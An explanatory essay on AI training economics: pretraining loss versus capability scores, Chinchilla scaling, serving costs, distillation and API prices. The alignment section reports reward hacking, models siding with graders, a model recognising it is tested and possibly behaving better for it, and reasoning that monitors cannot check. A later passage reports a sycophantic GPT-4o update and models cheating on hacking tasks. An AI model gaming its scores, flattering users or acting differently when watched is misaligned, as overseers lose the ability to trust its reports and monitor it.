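OpenAI reports its loss as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test text. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and one of 25% contributes 1.39. An average of 0.90 means that the correct token typically had a probability of about 41%, and an average of 0.76 means about 47%.

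The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders have never seen, so it should not be in any model's public training data. *GPT 4.5* reports that OpenAI's staff joke that a model "is its monorepo loss". The monorepo is the single repository that holds the code.

For capability, Kaplan used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compares that number to a chess player's Elo score. Each benchmark has a difficulty on the same scale, and a slope that describes how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve:

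expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)).

Software finds the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, so it can compare two models tested on different benchmarks. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 127 would be expected to score 21%, one with 137 would be expected to score 43%, and one with 149 would be expected to score 71%.

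Those three capability figures are the actual ones for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. The table gives the losses (lower is better) and scores that 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports from Kaplan's article.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

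GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost equally good pretraining, yet o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than any of them but scored only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. At OpenAI in this period, better post-training raised the score about twice as much as a larger pretraining run. Anthropic's models show a similar effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives their scores as 130, 133 and 140.

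Kaplan chose these examples to argue against limits based on loss alone, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. The choice doesn't undermine the comparison much, since the losses are OpenAI's own and all the models' test scores are on one scale. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. This could favour Claude but shouldn't affect comparisons among OpenAI's models.

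Part of o3's lead comes from test-time compute, which GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 don't use, and the index doesn't account for the cost of the extra tokens. o3 learned to use those tokens well in post-training, so the gain is real, but the customer pays for them with every request.

The scores are also specific to this index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page summarising one of Anthropic's system cards, Anthropic added its own benchmarks, most of them internal, to Epoch AI's public version, and the two versions can't be compared directly. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 174.6 on Anthropic's version and 164 on the public one, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

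The public index still supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that from April 2024 the best score rose almost twice as fast as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), noticed that at first only OpenAI's models improved faster. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. One possible explanation is that each company sped up when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic began later. The data are sparse, and other observers attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research.

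Post-training may still work mainly by drawing out ability that pretraining produced. Pachocki regards the other methods of AI development as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces, and Raschka writes that pretraining supplies knowledge and post-training gives access to it. The figures fit this view if GPT-4o's base model had a lot of ability that OpenAI had not yet learned to use. They don't fit the stronger claim that a thousand good examples are enough to bring that ability out, because GPT-4o was already a carefully tuned assistant.

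### Pretraining improves again

OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly after 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the 13 published losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Other ways of fitting the trend give an acceleration of between four and ten times.

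GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and pretraining improved little over the next three years apart from GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining gains resumed with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. OpenAI links these lower losses to new abilities. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

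The change may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of test text. It also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and an average per token depends on token length. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, according to Mowshowitz, who doubts it. The new way of dividing text can't explain the drop in 2026 if it was introduced only with GPT-4o, two years earlier.

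Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break in early 2026. Scores should have risen faster from then if better pretraining had simply added to the existing rate of progress. Three METR researchers suggested a reason in December. Models differ in how well they use additional output tokens as well as in how well they predict text, and progress in either can raise benchmark scores. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in their use of tokens at first and mainly in prediction later, while their scores rose steadily. METR published this as a preliminary note with less review than its reports usually get.

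If the suggestion is right, the relative value of post-training and pretraining changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2024 large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so an extra dollar OpenAI spent on it produced a large gain. By 2026 the company had probably made many of the easier gains from it, while its pretraining had more room to improve. The published figures can't establish this, because OpenAI changed both kinds of training between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

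Anthropic's figures have the same limitation. Its losses come from different data and can't be compared with OpenAI's. The table shows some of the models for which 机器之心 gives both a loss and a capability score:

| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
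| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Among the 2026 models in the table, those with lower loss generally score higher, so better pretraining and higher capability now go together, though only loosely. For example, an unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a slightly lower score (175.8 against 177.4). The loss of Anthropic's models fell faster in 2026 than before, but the decline sped up less than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's pretraining had kept improving before 2026.

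### A lower loss without a larger model

The 2026 figures don't necessarily show that size has become more important again. The 2020 scaling laws predicted loss from parameter counts for a fixed training method and kind of data, but a developer can also lower the loss with more text, better-chosen text or a better design. Choosing better text and improving the design give the same result for less computation, and are known as algorithmic progress. Kaplan says this progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years.

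The main evidence is a disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. Laws in California and New York use that number to define a frontier model. That threshold is about ten times the estimated training compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the leading Claude models may not have used vastly more compute than an open model that trails them. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

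A limit on compute doesn't determine the number of parameters. If training takes 6 operations per active parameter per token, a run of 10²⁶ operations with 20 tokens per parameter would produce a model with about 900 billion active parameters, trained on 18 trillion tokens. Developers now use much more text per parameter to reduce serving costs, up to 100 times as much according to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). At that extreme, the same run would produce a model with about 90 billion active parameters, trained on 180 trillion tokens. Anthropic's disclosure is compatible with either size, and a mixture-of-experts model could have even more parameters in total.

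To find out where algorithmic progress comes from, Patel and Han took a published model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply, and a model built with 2025 methods could match one built with 2019 methods using about 1/44 of the compute.

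Their largest runs took 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than Kaplan's threshold, and the split may be different at the frontier. Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter less for large models, which have room for lower-quality material. Better designs may bring greater gains at that scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. Where that happens, a developer needs a large run to get the full benefit of the better method, so it makes little sense to credit the gain to just one of them.

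Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning, even if no single run is enormous.

### Has Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 come true?

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that developers could not keep expanding post-training as quickly as they had been for much more than a year, and that OpenAI would soon have many more chips.

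The timing looks good, since OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again about five months later. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is also far below GPT-4.5's, but OpenAI has published no compute figure for any GPT-6 model. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis, and that chart would settle the question.

One informal account supports the forecast. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then put two years of accumulated research into a new model in about March 2026, and followed it with progressively larger runs. The gap of five or six months before GPT-6.2 is long enough for such a run, since the largest ones take three to four months by outside estimates. gw offers this as the simplest explanation and doesn't claim to know it is true.

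The forecast is more likely right than wrong, given how many chips OpenAI has added, but a much better GPT-6 doesn't confirm it. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models reached the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, OpenAI could have lowered its loss in much the same way.

### Training for ability is not training for alignment

The models that beat GPT-4.5 were post-trained differently from the one that beat GPT-3. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning rewarded answers that people were likely to prefer. Much of the reinforcement learning behind o3 and later models rewards correct solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming. Kaplan describes a single stage that teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how it divides its effort between these goals.

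Labellers preferred the small InstructGPT to GPT-3, although it scored lower on nearly every academic benchmark. o3 beat GPT-4.5 on benchmarks, so the newer result is stronger evidence that post-training can substitute for pretraining when the goal is capability. It provides almost no evidence about alignment, because the capability index doesn't measure whether people like a model's answers or whether the model respects their wishes. Some subscribers demanded GPT-4o back even though GPT-5 was more capable.

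Reinforcement learning aimed at improving ability may work against alignment. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of automatically scored tasks. Kaplan warns that a scoring mistake in even one task can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task well, and that heavier training makes this worse. This concern fits the experiments in which later versions of o3 sided more with their grader. Kaplan fears that a limit that applied only to pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more intensive reinforcement learning.

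Larger or better pretrained models may also be easier to align. Anthropic put four models through the same round of post-training and measured misaligned behaviour with automated tests, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

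OpenAI also worries that stronger pretraining will leave less reasoning for a human or a monitoring program to check, because its models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning as loss falls. Kaplan accepts this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier Claude models could. But monitoring programs also run on language models and should improve with the same pretraining, so Kaplan considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a test that varies pretraining and reinforcement learning separately and measures alignment after each.

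## What should a developer pay for: more parameters or better training?

A developer can spend money on a larger model, on more training text for a model of the same size, or on better post-training. The developer pays for training once, but a larger model also makes every served token more expensive. If the developer already has a capable base model with little post-training, more post-training is usually the first thing to buy, because it costs little and doesn't change the cost of serving. A larger model becomes a better purchase once the cheap gains from training have run out, or when it can help train many small ones.

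### What InstructGPT cost to train

Ouyang and colleagues give the compute for the 175-billion-parameter version, in petaflop/s-days:

| Stage | Compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| RLHF | 60 | 1.6% |

The RLHF run used sixty petaflop/s-days of compute, or about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations. At 350 billion operations per token, that is enough to serve about 15 billion tokens. A service that handles two billion tokens a day would use that much compute in about a week.

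RLHF probably accounts for a larger share of the cost than of the operations. Much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which uses only a small part of a chip's top speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that developers get 15% to 35% of top speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, and pay $1.50 to $3.00 an hour to rent an Nvidia H800 chip. At 25% for pretraining, 10% for reinforcement learning and $2 an hour, pretraining GPT-3 would cost about $700,000 today and InstructGPT's RLHF about $29,000, or 4% as much. OpenAI used older chips and probably paid far more for both.

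These figures also exclude labour costs. OpenAI did not report what it paid its 40 or so contractors. At an assumed $15 an hour, 40 people working full time would cost $24,000 a week, so at today's chip prices a few weeks of labelling would cost more than the computing for the whole RLHF run. The research team's salaries would add to this.

Failed runs and experiments are missing too. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. They put the share at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went on work such as trial runs, generating training data and models that were never released. If InstructGPT's final run also used about a tenth of its project's compute, the whole project took about 17% as much compute as GPT-3's final run. Pretraining GPT-3 needed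 experiments as well, so the true ratio between the two projects could still be close to the one in the table.

### How to divide a training budget

A developer with a fixed training budget has to choose between more parameters and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula to their losses:

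L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted exactly. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from training on too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget, 1% more parameters means about 1% less text. The best division is the one where that swap no longer helps, which happens when

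αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

GPT-3 was far from this point. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes the parameter term 0.061 and the text term 0.251. By the formula, 1% more text would have reduced GPT-3's loss more than three times as much as 1% more parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should both grow by a factor of about 3.2. They attribute the difference partly to the fact that the earlier experiments used the same learning-rate schedule for training runs of every length. The schedule sets how much the parameters are adjusted at each point in training, and it works best when it matches the length of the run.

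To test the new rule, the DeepMind researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. It beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects and did worse in four. It also costs a quarter as much as Gopher to serve.

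Chinchilla follows the rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, GPT-3's training budget would have been enough for a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, which would cost less than a third as much to serve as GPT-3. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio is optimal only for a fixed training budget, and a developer who expects many customers also has to consider the cost of serving them.

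### When a smaller model pays for itself

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* holds model quality fixed and minimises the total cost of training and serving. A smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more text, up to a limit. It costs more to train than a model with the Chinchilla-optimal ratio of text to parameters but less to run, so it becomes cheaper overall once enough people use it.

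The number of served tokens at which this happens follows from the two rules for compute. Let s mark the small model and l the large one, and let T be the number of tokens served. The total costs are equal when

6·Ns·Ds + 2·Ns·T = 6·Nl·Dl + 2·Nl·T.

Collecting the terms with T on one side and dividing by 2(Nl − Ns) gives

T = 3(Ns·Ds − Nl·Dl) / (Nl − Ns).

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, but with only 10 billion parameters. The larger model's two reducible terms are 0.083 for size and 0.163 for text, a total of 0.247. The smaller model's size term is 0.162, so to match that total its text term must fall to 0.085, which requires about 14.5 trillion tokens.

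Training the small model then takes 8.7 × 10²³ operations, 48% more than training the large one. Serving a token takes 20 billion operations with the small model instead of 140 billion. Dividing the extra training compute by the saving per token gives a break-even point of about 2.3 trillion tokens. A service that handles ten billion tokens a day would reach it in under eight months. At two billion a day it would take more than three years, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

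Developers do train small models on very large amounts of data. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter. But developers have to choose a model's size before they know how much it will be used, and a small model trained this way will have cost more than necessary if few people use it.

Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training. If an operation costs m times as much in serving as in training, the break-even point is divided by m, so with m = 10 it would be 230 billion tokens. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model trained at the standard ratio, with two trillion tokens of demand, uses only 1.3% more operations than the most efficient model of equal quality but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

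### How reliable is the formula?

The worked example depends heavily on the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a chart and found that the published formula fits them badly. One cause was that β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the text term about 13% too large for a typical run. The other, which Hoffmann's team confirmed, was that the fitting software had stopped before it found the best constants.

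The table repeats the calculation with three sets of constants, for models that have to match 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Constants | 10B: training tokens | 10B: break-even | 20B: training tokens | 20B: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 14.5 trillion | 2.3 trillion | 4.3 trillion | cheaper from the start |
| Published, unrounded | 24.9 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 5.3 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
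| Refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues | no amount is enough | – | 16.2 trillion | 13.6 trillion |

With the rounded constants, a 20-billion-parameter model would match Chinchilla and cost less to train. That contradicts Hoffmann's other two methods, which supported a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula agrees with them. It also implies that a 10-billion-parameter model can never match Chinchilla, because the smaller model's size term alone (0.160) is larger than Chinchilla's whole reducible loss (0.157). This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the constants, so the refit doesn't prove that matching is impossible.

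The rule of thumb has therefore held up better in the dispute than the formula has. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when α and β are nearly equal, the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget. Predictions about very long training runs, which a developer needs to calculate a break-even point, are much more sensitive to the constants.

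*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* tested long runs directly, on 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling through the longest runs, which used 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others. But it fell more slowly than a formula fitted to ordinary runs predicts. The first two rows of the table therefore probably understate the cost of small models, since 14.5 trillion tokens is 1,450 per parameter for a 10-billion-parameter model.

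Very long pretraining may also make post-training less effective. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that models trained this way are harder to fine-tune. In its experiments, fine-tuning slightly reduced the best number of training tokens per parameter, though it stayed far above 20. A developer who plans a lot of post-training might therefore stop pretraining a little sooner than the break-even formula suggests.

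### Distillation still needs a large model

Distillation is another way to get a good small model. In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from one correct next token at a time. When developers use distillation for pretraining, a larger teacher model instead supplies a probability for every possible next token. After "she poured the coffee into the", the text might continue with "cup", but the teacher also gives some probability to "mug" and "pot" and almost none to "piano". The smaller student model learns from all of these probabilities.

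Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. At equal compute, distillation did better only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and the student's training budget was below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough text or compute, ordinary training did at least as well. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher is therefore better off training it directly.

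In these experiments, a better teacher produced a better student only up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher made the student worse. Busbridge and colleagues attribute this to a gap in learning capacity, because a strong teacher's predictions are too hard for a weak student to imitate. A company's best model may therefore not be the best teacher for a very small model.

Running the teacher also costs money. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher processes a trillion tokens for a 10-billion-parameter student, the rules of thumb give 1.4 × 10²³ operations for running the teacher and 0.6 × 10²³ for training the student. The teacher therefore uses 70% of the compute, even though customers will only use the student. The developer can reduce the cost per student by saving the teacher's predictions and reusing them for several students.

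Distillation therefore changes why a developer would pay for more parameters. A company that sells a family of models can spread the cost of one large model across the smaller ones, so the large model may be worth training even if few customers pay for it directly. The benefit is smaller for a company that sells only one small model, unless it can distill that model from another company's large one.

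Some companies distil competitors' models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Such exchanges give a competitor the model's answers but usually not its full token probabilities, so the student model learns less from each token. The earlier experiments with ChatGPT conversations suggest that copying answers transfers style more easily than broad knowledge, though they used far less data. The threat of distillation still reduces what a developer can expect to earn from a larger model.

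The advantage of size also fades as methods improve. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run with ten times the compute reaches a capability about 15 months before the original budget could. Research on better methods is expensive, so a developer can benefit by waiting only if others publish their methods or let them leak.

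### Test-time compute moves the cost to use

A developer can also train a smaller model and use more computation on each request, for example by having the model reason at length, or by generating several answers and keeping one that passes a check.

Roberts and colleagues studied the second method. They trained or collected 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters and gave each the same compute per answer, so smaller models got more attempts. A model with N parameters gets k = C/2N attempts from a budget of C operations per token served. With their budget of 2 billion operations, a model with 37 million parameters got 27 attempts and one with 901 million got a single attempt.

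The small models had also trained on much more text, so that every model in the comparison used the same training compute. The scores show how often at least one attempt was correct:

| Task | Small model, long training | Model near 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37M) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
| Simple factual recall | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
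| Science questions (SciQ), after fine-tuning on answers | 66.8% (84M) | 57.6% (347M) |

The smaller model did better than the larger one on all eight tasks before fine-tuning, and on all three that the researchers tested after fine-tuning. Its advantage comes from the number of attempts.

The extra attempts are useful only if something can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run tests on each candidate program, but a person asking for medical advice can't tell which of 27 answers is right. All the models were tiny by commercial standards, and most commercial models reason at length instead of making many separate attempts. The experiment is good evidence that the best size depends on how people will use a model, but a developer can't use it to choose the size of a commercial model.

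Extra work per answer also reduces the saving from a small model. If the small model needs r tokens for every token the large one writes, the break-even formula becomes

T = 3(Ns·Ds − Nl·Dl) / (Nl − r·Ns),

where T counts the large model's tokens. In the example with 10 and 70 billion parameters, the break-even point rises from 2.3 trillion tokens to 3.5 trillion when r is 3 and 14 trillion when r is 6. Once r reaches 7, the small model is no cheaper to run and never recovers its extra training cost.

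One clear advantage of test-time compute over parameters is that the developer can vary it for each request. A dense model uses all its parameters even on easy requests, but a reasoning model can use a few tokens on a greeting and thousands on a proof. Test-time compute suits a service with a few hard requests among many easy ones, as long as the smaller model knows enough to solve the hard ones. However, more of the burden falls on customers, who wait longer and pay more.

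### Was alignment the better investment?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that investing in the alignment of existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models". For customers like OpenAI's, this was right by a wide margin. In preference tests by Askell and colleagues, a tenfold increase in size was worth about 180 Elo points. By that rough conversion, InstructGPT's 85% preference rate over GPT-3 of the same size corresponds to about 300 points, or a nearly fiftyfold increase in size. Its 71% rate over GPT-3 with a good prompt corresponds to about 155 points, or a sevenfold increase.

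Alignment is better value even at the lower figure. A model seven times larger, trained on the same text, would cost seven times as much to train and to serve. RLHF added less than 2% to the training compute and nothing to the cost of serving each token. The conversion is rough because the two experiments used different models and raters, but even a large error would not change the conclusion.

However, the claim compares alignment only with size, and in 2022 training on more text was also worth paying for. Chinchilla had 40% of GPT-3's parameters and used less than twice its training compute, but scored 24 points higher on the exam questions. RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several benchmarks. A developer would have gained more from better pretraining if its customers wanted accurate answers to exam-like questions, and more from RLHF if they wanted help with writing.

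The claim also concerns the first round of alignment, and later rounds improve the model less. Returns were already falling during InstructGPT's training. Its preference rates imply that supervised fine-tuning produced about 40% of the total improvement over GPT-3, measured in log-odds, with 8% of the post-training compute, and that RLHF produced the other 60% with the remaining 92%. This estimate relies on chained comparisons, which exaggerate margins, and it ignores the cost of writing the demonstrations. Optimising harder against the same reward model would eventually have made the answers worse.

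New methods can raise the returns again. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for reasoning did this before GPT-5, but developers have since spent more heavily on it and used up some of the easy gains.

Nobody outside the leading companies knows what post-training costs them now. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president's testimony that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Neither figure separates post-training from pretraining, research or serving. Olmo 3 gives some idea of the change, since post-training took about 16% of the training time for its 32-billion-parameter version.

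At InstructGPT's prices, a developer could double post-training for less than 2% of the cost of pretraining, so almost any improvement justified it. When post-training takes 16% of the budget, doubling it costs about as much as making the pretraining run a fifth larger, and the developer has to compare how much each would improve the model. The 2022 claim is a poor guide for a company that already does a lot of post-training. It still applies to a company that starts with a good open-weight base model and has done little to adapt it to its customers.

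### Will firms pay for alignment that customers don't notice?

InstructGPT showed that alignment could be good business, because it gave customers a more useful product and cost OpenAI a small fraction of what a larger model would have. Ouyang and colleagues saw this as important for safety too, because developers might not adopt a method with a high alignment tax. Firms will pay, without outside pressure, for training that makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

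Firms may pay only for the improvements that help sales. A customer notices within minutes if a model ignores instructions, but would have to compare thousands of answers to notice that it treats one group of people slightly worse than another. Suppose fixing a fault costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of harm, but only $500,000 of that harm falls on customers who would notice it. A firm that considers only its sales would not fix the fault.

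Customers could notice that InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3 and invented fewer facts. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when the prompt asked it to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that request. When asked to be as biased as possible, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It did not significantly improve on two tests of social bias.

These results don't show that commercial motives were the cause. Bias may be harder to remove, and the researchers measured and published the failures themselves. Better pretraining didn't solve the problem either. Chinchilla was much more truthful than Gopher on TruthfulQA (43.6% against 29.5% without examples in the prompt), but its average toxicity score was about the same (0.087 against 0.081).

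OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update is evidence on both sides. The company released the update without testing for sycophancy and withdrew it only after the fault had become public, but it did give up a version that had done well with users. OpenAI and Anthropic also test for behaviour that few customers would ever see, such as a model cheating on hacking tasks or recognising that it is being tested. Concern about reputation, regulation and future risks evidently leads them to pay for some alignment that doesn't directly affect sales.

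The spread of agents probably strengthens the commercial incentive, because customers notice when a model makes an unauthorised payment or deletes their files. The effect is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else. Fraudsters want a model that helps them write convincing emails, and their victims have no say in which model they buy. Published safety tests, legal liability and regulation can give firms a reason to prevent such harm even when customers would not pay them to.

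## Which size do customers choose when they pay for it?

Paying customers use cheap models for large volumes of routine work, but many still choose the most expensive ones for programming and other jobs where a mistake costs more than the tokens. Their purchases are in one way better evidence of usefulness than votes, because API customers have to decide whether a better model is worth the extra money. Caoui's analysis of votes on Arena found that users value capability highly, but Arena's voters pay nothing for a better model. Price is an imperfect stand-in for size, though, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't disclose their models' parameter counts.

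### Tiers and prices

API customers pay separately for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. These were the standard prices per million tokens in late 2026:

| Input / output | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | – |
| $4 / $20 | – | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
| $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – |
| $0.10 / $0.50 | GPT-6 Luna | Claude Haiku 5.5 | – |

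Haiku's price comes from Blanco's *Cuánto cuesta la API de Claude en 2026 y cómo calcularlo* (2026), and the other Claude prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and *Pricing*. Astra's price comes from a price tracker's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), and the other two OpenAI prices come from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models, slashing API costs* (2026). The price shown for Argon is the one Google planned to charge from 1 December, up from an introductory rate, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026).

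OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same in three of the four tiers. The models in each row are very unlikely to also be the same size, so competition must have a large influence on the prices.

The price history of GPT-5.6 Luna shows the same thing. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% at the end of July, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. OpenAI initially kept the price of its top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same. Three weeks later, it introduced a promotional price that cut Sol's output from $30 to $20, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum.

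Price is more informative when comparing models that one company sells at the same time. A company is unlikely to keep selling a large model for less than it costs to run, so an eightyfold price difference between Fable and Haiku probably reflects a large difference in computation per token. It may also reflect a higher profit margin on the model with fewer rivals.

Prices per token are also hard to compare between companies, because their models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* reports that one file of code took 681 tokens on the GPT-5 models and 1,178 on the newest Claude models of July 2026. For English prose, the Claude models used about 1.4 times as many tokens. If those ratios still hold, Sonnet 5.5 costs considerably more than GPT-6 Sol for the same text, even though their prices per token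 are identical. Playcode sells an AI coding tool, but anyone can check its token counts.

Anthropic's pricing page gives an example of an hour-long coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens. At the prices in the table, those tokens would cost $1.00 with Fable 5.2, $0.50 with Opus 5.5, $0.25 with Sonnet 5.5 and just over a cent with Haiku 5.5. In practice the four models would use different numbers of tokens for the same work.

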